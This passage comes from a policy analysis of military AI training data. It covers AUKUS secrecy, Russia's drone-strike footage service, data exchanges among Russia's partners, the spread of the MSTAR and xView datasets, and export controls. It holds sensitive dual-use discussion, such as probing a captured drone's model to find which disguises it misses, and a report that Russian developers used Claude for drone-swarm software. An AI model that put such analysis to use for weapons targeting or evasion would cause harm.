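Outsiders see much less than the partners do. The three governments say that the P-8A algorithm finds submarines faster than human operators, but they have not published how many it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Each has also kept its review of AUKUS secret. The UK Cabinet Office's *AUKUS* (2026) explains that Britain withheld its review to keep American and Australian contributions confidential. Joint work can therefore add a reason for secrecy, because each partner has to protect the others' information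 as well as its own.

Friendly states outside the group may also lose access. In *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, Groffman describes how a coast guard might be told that a ship near an undersea cable is suspicious without seeing the sonar recording or satellite track behind the warning. Australia's export rules reinforce the divide. Since 2024 they have removed many permit requirements within AUKUS but tightened controls on sensitive transfers to most other countries. Groffman, a lawyer for a defence company, accepts that the partners cannot show everyone their raw data, but suggests that they tell outsiders how confident they are in a warning, give them a way to question it, and set out what a state must do to gain more access.

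To reassure rivals, the partners could publish how they test the software, as CNAS suggests, and describe what a crew must check before treating an alert as real. These disclosures would reveal little to China about where its submarines are vulnerable, and they would give Chinese officials some evidence that a false alarm is unlikely to lead straight to an attack.

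## How rivals respond and how shared data spreads

On 12 October 2026, seven weeks after Britain signed up to use Avengers Labs, Russia's Ministry of Defence announced a similar service that lets Russian developers train military AI on video from drone strikes. Russia had begun collecting the data more than a year earlier, so the service may not have been a response to the sharing, although the timing suggests it was.

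### A Russian version of Avengers Labs

More than 40 organisations had already connected to the Russian defence ministry's service for training military neural networks, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны появился сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения* (2026). The service holds footage from several kinds of drone, including FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. The ministry has written a standard set of categories for the data. Developers upload their results, which the ministry checks and can use for further training, so one company's work may improve everyone's data. The ministry plans to put the trained networks into combat drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

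The footage may give a one-sided picture of the war. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения. Подробности* (2026) describes the archive as video of successful strikes. A detector trained only on such video would have few examples of vehicles that hid from a drone or fooled it, which are the examples it most needs. Kommersant refers more broadly to the results of drone use, so the archive may also include failures.

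The clearest claim that Russia was responding to the West comes from the state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Military's AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO's Experiments* (2026). The article relies on military analyst Alexei Leonkov and quotes no official. Leonkov says Ukraine's backers are adapting military AI for the battlefield and testing it against Russia and Iran. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that the ministry gave a vaguer purpose, to help Russian troops adapt to modern challenges in AI. Neither explanation singles out foreign access to Ukrainian data.

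### What Russia had already started

Russia was working on AI-guided drones well before Ukraine opened its data to foreigners. Its Lancet-3 attack drones reportedly had trouble with automatic target lock in late 2023 and early 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In August 2024, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created Rubicon, a centre for drone research, procurement, training and combat, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

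Russia began collecting drone data systematically in 2025. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that by early that year Russian military scholars were complaining that their forces had no full system for managing drones. They put Russia 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which already had its DELTA system. Around the middle of 2025, Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflicted. Staff showed him the database in late August, in a video that CSIS thinks was probably made partly for propaganda. The software links each operator's footage to a personal number, which makes it hard to exaggerate results, and all the stored material goes into AI training sets.

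Russia has plenty of footage. A senior officer in its drone forces told an interviewer that Russian troops hit about 300 targets a day and that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. At that rate Russia would hit more than 100,000 targets a year, many of them on video. Sorting and labelling the recordings is harder, but the common categories in the October service should help.

| Russian step | Date | Could allied sharing explain it? |
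|---|---|---|
| Rubicon drone centre | August 2024 | No, it came well before |
| Database of drone strikes | Mid-2025 | Unlikely, though the dates are close |
| Data service for developers | October 2026 | Perhaps its timing, but probably not its existence |

The database is the hardest of these to judge. Britain and Ukraine agreed in June 2025 to give British manufacturers front-line data, and CSIS cannot date the first Russian orders precisely. But Russian scholars had described the problem months earlier, when they compared Russia with Ukraine's own system.

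Ukraine's Avengers Labs is also a closer model for Russia's October service than the British agreement is. Ukraine opened the platform to its own companies in August, and Russia then did much the same for its own developers. Antoniuk reports that the British government called the Ukrainian platform a "goldmine of battlefield data", and such praise may have encouraged Russia to move faster or to publicise its version. But a country that already had the footage and believed it was behind in a war had good reason to build such a service anyway.

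Russia was still competing with Ukraine. The formal models suggest that how a lagging state sees the technology gap can drive a race. But Ukraine would have opened this gap by using DELTA even if it had never admitted a foreign partner.

### What Moscow and Beijing have objected to

On 27 August, three days after Britain and Ukraine signed their agreement, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova told London to abandon its "hostile" line. She complained that Britain was giving Ukraine the technical data to manufacture Storm Shadow cruise missiles (Mironov, *В МИД РФ призвали Лондон отказаться от враждебной линии*, 2026). Russia also threatened to strike British military sites and equipment in Ukraine and beyond if Ukraine used British weapons on Russian territory (Vedomosti, *Захарова предупредила Британию об ответе на удары ее оружием по России*, 2026). These statements suggest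 that Moscow was more worried about missiles that can reach Russia than about images for training AI.

Russian state media have also exaggerated the size of Ukraine's dataset. In November, Sputnik's Chinese service, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Ukraine had opened a database of 5 million battlefield videos and wanted licences to the resulting technology in return (*《纽约时报》：基辅向人工智能武器开发商提供战场影像以换取相关技术使用许可*, 2026). Ukraine's ministry claims 5 million frames. If each video lasted ten seconds, 5 million videos would run to about 14,000 hours, whereas 5 million frames would make less than 56 hours of footage. Intelligence services presumably know the difference, but politicians and the public may not, and an inflated figure can support a case for spending more.

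China has objected most clearly to AUKUS. When the partners announced the pact in September 2021, China's foreign ministry said it would intensify the arms race. The partners first processed one another's sonobuoy data more than two years later, so China was not reacting to the joint algorithm. It was probably reacting mainly to the plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. China already had its own reasons to invest in finding submarines, since Chinese shipbuilders had proposed a network of seabed sensors, the "Underwater Great Wall", by 2016. AUKUS may have strengthened those reasons.

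Neither the United States nor Russia has shown much interest in limits that might slow the competition. Militarnyi reports that the two countries removed provisions from a draft UN document on autonomous weapons. The provisions would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Because the two rivals agreed on this, the removal cannot be explained only as a Russian response to Western data sharing.

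### What Russia exchanges with China, Iran and North Korea

Russia's partners could also share combat data with one another. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's exchanges of parts, drones and training with China and Iran, but reports no transfer of combat datasets. The table adds North Korea, which Bondar's study of Russia's partnerships does not cover.

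| Partner | Documented | Reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| China | Talks in February 2024 on doctrine for military AI; internships for Russian engineering students | Chinese officers studying the war from behind Russian lines |
| Iran | Shahed drones and help with making them in Russia; a memorandum on AI in 2025 | Iran using Russian-built drones against the United Arab Emirates in 2026 |
| North Korea | Troops who fought in Russia's Kursk region | Russian help with producing Shahed-type drones |

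The allegations vary in strength. Reuters based its April 2025 report about the Chinese officers on unnamed officials. The claim about North Korean drone production came from Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, who had an interest in alarming Ukraine's allies. The report about Iran rests on a drone's serial number, which is better evidence, but it shows only that hardware travelled.

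People may matter more than files in spreading combat knowledge. North Korean soldiers who survived Kursk know how drones hunt infantry, and they can teach others without bringing back any images. The first North Korean troops arrived in autumn 2024, and Russia and North Korea both acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. Iran began supplying Russia with drones in 2022. These exchanges all started before Ukraine opened its data to allies in March 2026, so that decision cannot have caused them.

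A future exchange of images would make sense for both Russia and its partners. Russian drones have filmed Leopard and Abrams tanks in combat, and China, Iran or North Korea might one day face the same equipment. China has little comparable footage but is the main channel through which Russia gets Western chips, according to Bondar, so Russia and China have something to trade. The standard categories in Russia's new service would also make its data easier for a partner to use. Outsiders might not learn of such a trade for years.

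Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects closer ties between technology companies and armed forces to increase distrust and perhaps split AI into competing political blocs, though she calls her conclusions speculative. Russia does not yet fit neatly into such a bloc, since more than half of the 705 AI-relevant parts that Bondar examined from captured or crashed Russian drones came from companies based in the United States.

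### China's shortage of combat data

China has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The writers worried that the People's Liberation Army struggled to collect and manage the data it needed and had little recent combat experience to draw on. They were writing before Ukraine opened its data, so the weakness they described already existed by then.

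Simulation is one substitute. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had generated 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds. Such scenarios could help officers practise decisions, but they cannot train a detector to recognise a damaged tank in infrared images. They also depend on their designers' assumptions about war, so a Chinese planner who had never seen how Ukrainian crews hide vehicles from drones might leave those methods out.

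Western access to Ukrainian images could make this shortage feel more urgent in Beijing, because the images let Britain and Denmark learn from a war they are not fighting. That would give China a reason to spend more on simulation or ask Russia for footage, but so far no public evidence links a particular Chinese decision to the Ukrainian agreements.

### What MSTAR and xView gave other countries

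The spread of openly released American datasets is easier to trace, because researchers name them in their papers. The US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored the collection of the MSTAR radar images in the mid-1990s and later released many of them. Chinese researchers have used them extensively, including at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army. Sizhe Chen and colleagues, who reached 99 per cent accuracy on MSTAR in 2016, worked at Fudan University in Shanghai.

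MSTAR revealed few American secrets. Nine of the ten vehicles in the standard test are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank, and the tenth is a bulldozer. A Chinese detector trained on images of them would have learned to recognise the equipment of Russia and its customers, but not American tanks. The images do show what one American radar could do in the 1990s, but that information is now out of date.

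The methods were probably more useful than the data itself. Engineers who had learned to build a good classifier on MSTAR could apply the same techniques to secret Chinese images of American or Taiwanese vehicles. Hecker made a similar point about what China learned from American nuclear laboratories. Published papers show how researchers trained their models but not what the Chinese military put into service, so nobody outside China can say how much MSTAR contributed to any weapon.

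In 2025 China's National University of Defense Technology released its own radar dataset, ATRNet-STAR, with more than 190,000 images of 40 types of vehicle. Its creators described MSTAR, an American dataset, as the only earlier public radar dataset of vehicles. MSTAR seems to have given Chinese researchers a starting point and a common test for many years, until they could collect a dataset about ten times larger.

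xView spread in a similar way but probably mattered less. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's innovation unit released it in 2018, with more than 1 million labelled objects in satellite images. Its 60 categories are mostly civilian, such as cars, buildings, cranes and ships, and do not include tanks. Researchers at Wuhan University have used it to test models that analyse satellite images. They also had alternatives. A team led from Wuhan published a large collection of labelled aerial images, DOTA, at about the same time, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released one with more than 1 million labelled objects in 2021. Withholding xView would have cost Chinese researchers a useful test but is unlikely to have delayed them for long.

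Openness also helped the United States, because researchers outside the government exposed the problem with MSTAR's similar backgrounds, which could otherwise have gone unnoticed in a military programme.

These cases provide little evidence of what would happen if a state released real combat images. MSTAR shows parked vehicles, and xView shows mostly civilian scenes from above. Ukraine's images show camouflaged, damaged and moving vehicles in a current war, the material Chinese writers say their army lacks.

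### Open release and closed platforms

Open release lets anyone copy the images, while Avengers Labs keeps them inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Enabled Intelligence falls between the two, supplying its drone footage to approved NATO and Ukrainian users (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*).

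| | Open release | Approved users | Closed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MSTAR, xView | Enabled Intelligence's footage | Avengers Labs |
| How a rival could get the images | Download them | Steal a copy or pose as a customer | Break into the platform |
| What the owner can stop later | Almost nothing | New deliveries | New training |
| What can still spread | Images, methods and models | Images, methods and models | Methods and models |

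The risk of a leak rises with the number of organisations that hold a dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With two holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent. With 50 holders, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A closed platform keeps the number of holders low, though a single break-in could expose all the data.

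Closed platforms also cannot keep a trained model out of enemy hands once it is deployed on a drone. Ukrainian specialists take apart captured Russian drones and have found Nvidia computers in some of them that can run AI on board. They also examined the V2U, a Russian drone with no equipment for receiving an operator's commands, and Bondar concludes that it probably selects its own targets. Russian engineers could likewise take apart a captured British drone. If they recovered a working copy of its model, they could test it on thousands of pictures to learn which disguises it fails to detect, without seeing the Ukrainian images used to train it.

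A rival can also advance without anyone's military dataset. According to Bondar, Russian developers adapt models whose weights anyone can download, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had identified Russian developers who used its Claude model to write software for a swarm of strike drones. Keeping images secret may slow work on target recognition but does little to slow work on the rest of the software.

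### Whether export controls could cover training data

Governments designed export controls mainly for goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model built into a weapon fits these controls fairly well, because the lists already cover software specially designed for military use. A folder of labelled tank pictures is harder to classify, because it can help a developer build a targeting system but contains no instructions for building one. Ukraine avoids some of this uncertainty by classifying models from its own platform as military goods.

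Most Western controls also exempt information that is already public, including datasets such as MSTAR and xView. The United States has tried some narrower rules. In January 2020 it began requiring licences for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, but not for the images themselves. In January 2025 it adopted a control on the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, then announced in May that it would scrap the whole rule. The control would not have covered a vehicle detector, which is far too small a model. Another rule, from April 2025, restricts sales of Americans' sensitive personal data and some government location data to countries such as China and Russia, but would not normally apply to images of Russian tanks.

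The rules for synthetic data are even less clear. When Mantellassi wrote in 2024, no legislation dealt with it specifically. Under ordinary rules, the treatment of a dataset would probably depend largely on what it revealed. Simulated radar images reproducing the exact settings of a secret sensor might count as controlled technical information, while images made from public 3D models probably would not.

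Mantellassi raises the possibility of an international market in synthetic datasets, where malicious actors could buy the data they need to build disruptive AI systems. He asks whether states should monitor or restrict this trade, and whether they should put some kinds of datasets on export control lists. He leaves these questions to future research.

The case for controls is strongest for real combat images. They are expensive to label, few states can collect them, and nobody can recall them after a sale. A licence requirement would make a company check its customer before handing over the files, and would give prosecutors grounds to act if the company lied. It could also cover onward transfer, so that a British company could not sell a model trained on Ukrainian data to a third country without permission. Even delaying a transfer would help, because battlefield data goes out of date.

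Export controls on military training data would be hard to enforce. Bondar describes how restricted chips still reach Russia through China and Hong Kong, and how Indian companies shipped Russia advanced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other high-performance parts. Customs officers can at least find chips in a shipment, whereas a dataset can be copied across a border over an encrypted connection. International agreement would also be difficult because the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their control lists, does not include China and requires consensus among members that have long included Russia.

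Broad controls could also do harm. The same picture of a truck can train a targeting system or a program that counts traffic, so officials would have to judge datasets by their likely use. University researchers might stop publishing radar or satellite images to avoid legal trouble, and fewer outsiders would then find faults like the one in MSTAR. Controlling simulated images would have little benefit anyway, because a rival could make its own as quickly and cheaply as Camus and colleagues did.

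A narrow rule therefore looks more sensible than a general control on training data. It would cover labelled combat images, models trained on them, and synthetic data that reproduces a secret sensor's output, but not images that anyone could simulate from public models. Officials would have to focus on the first transfer, when they can still identify the supplier and the customer, because they would have little hope of tracking later copies.
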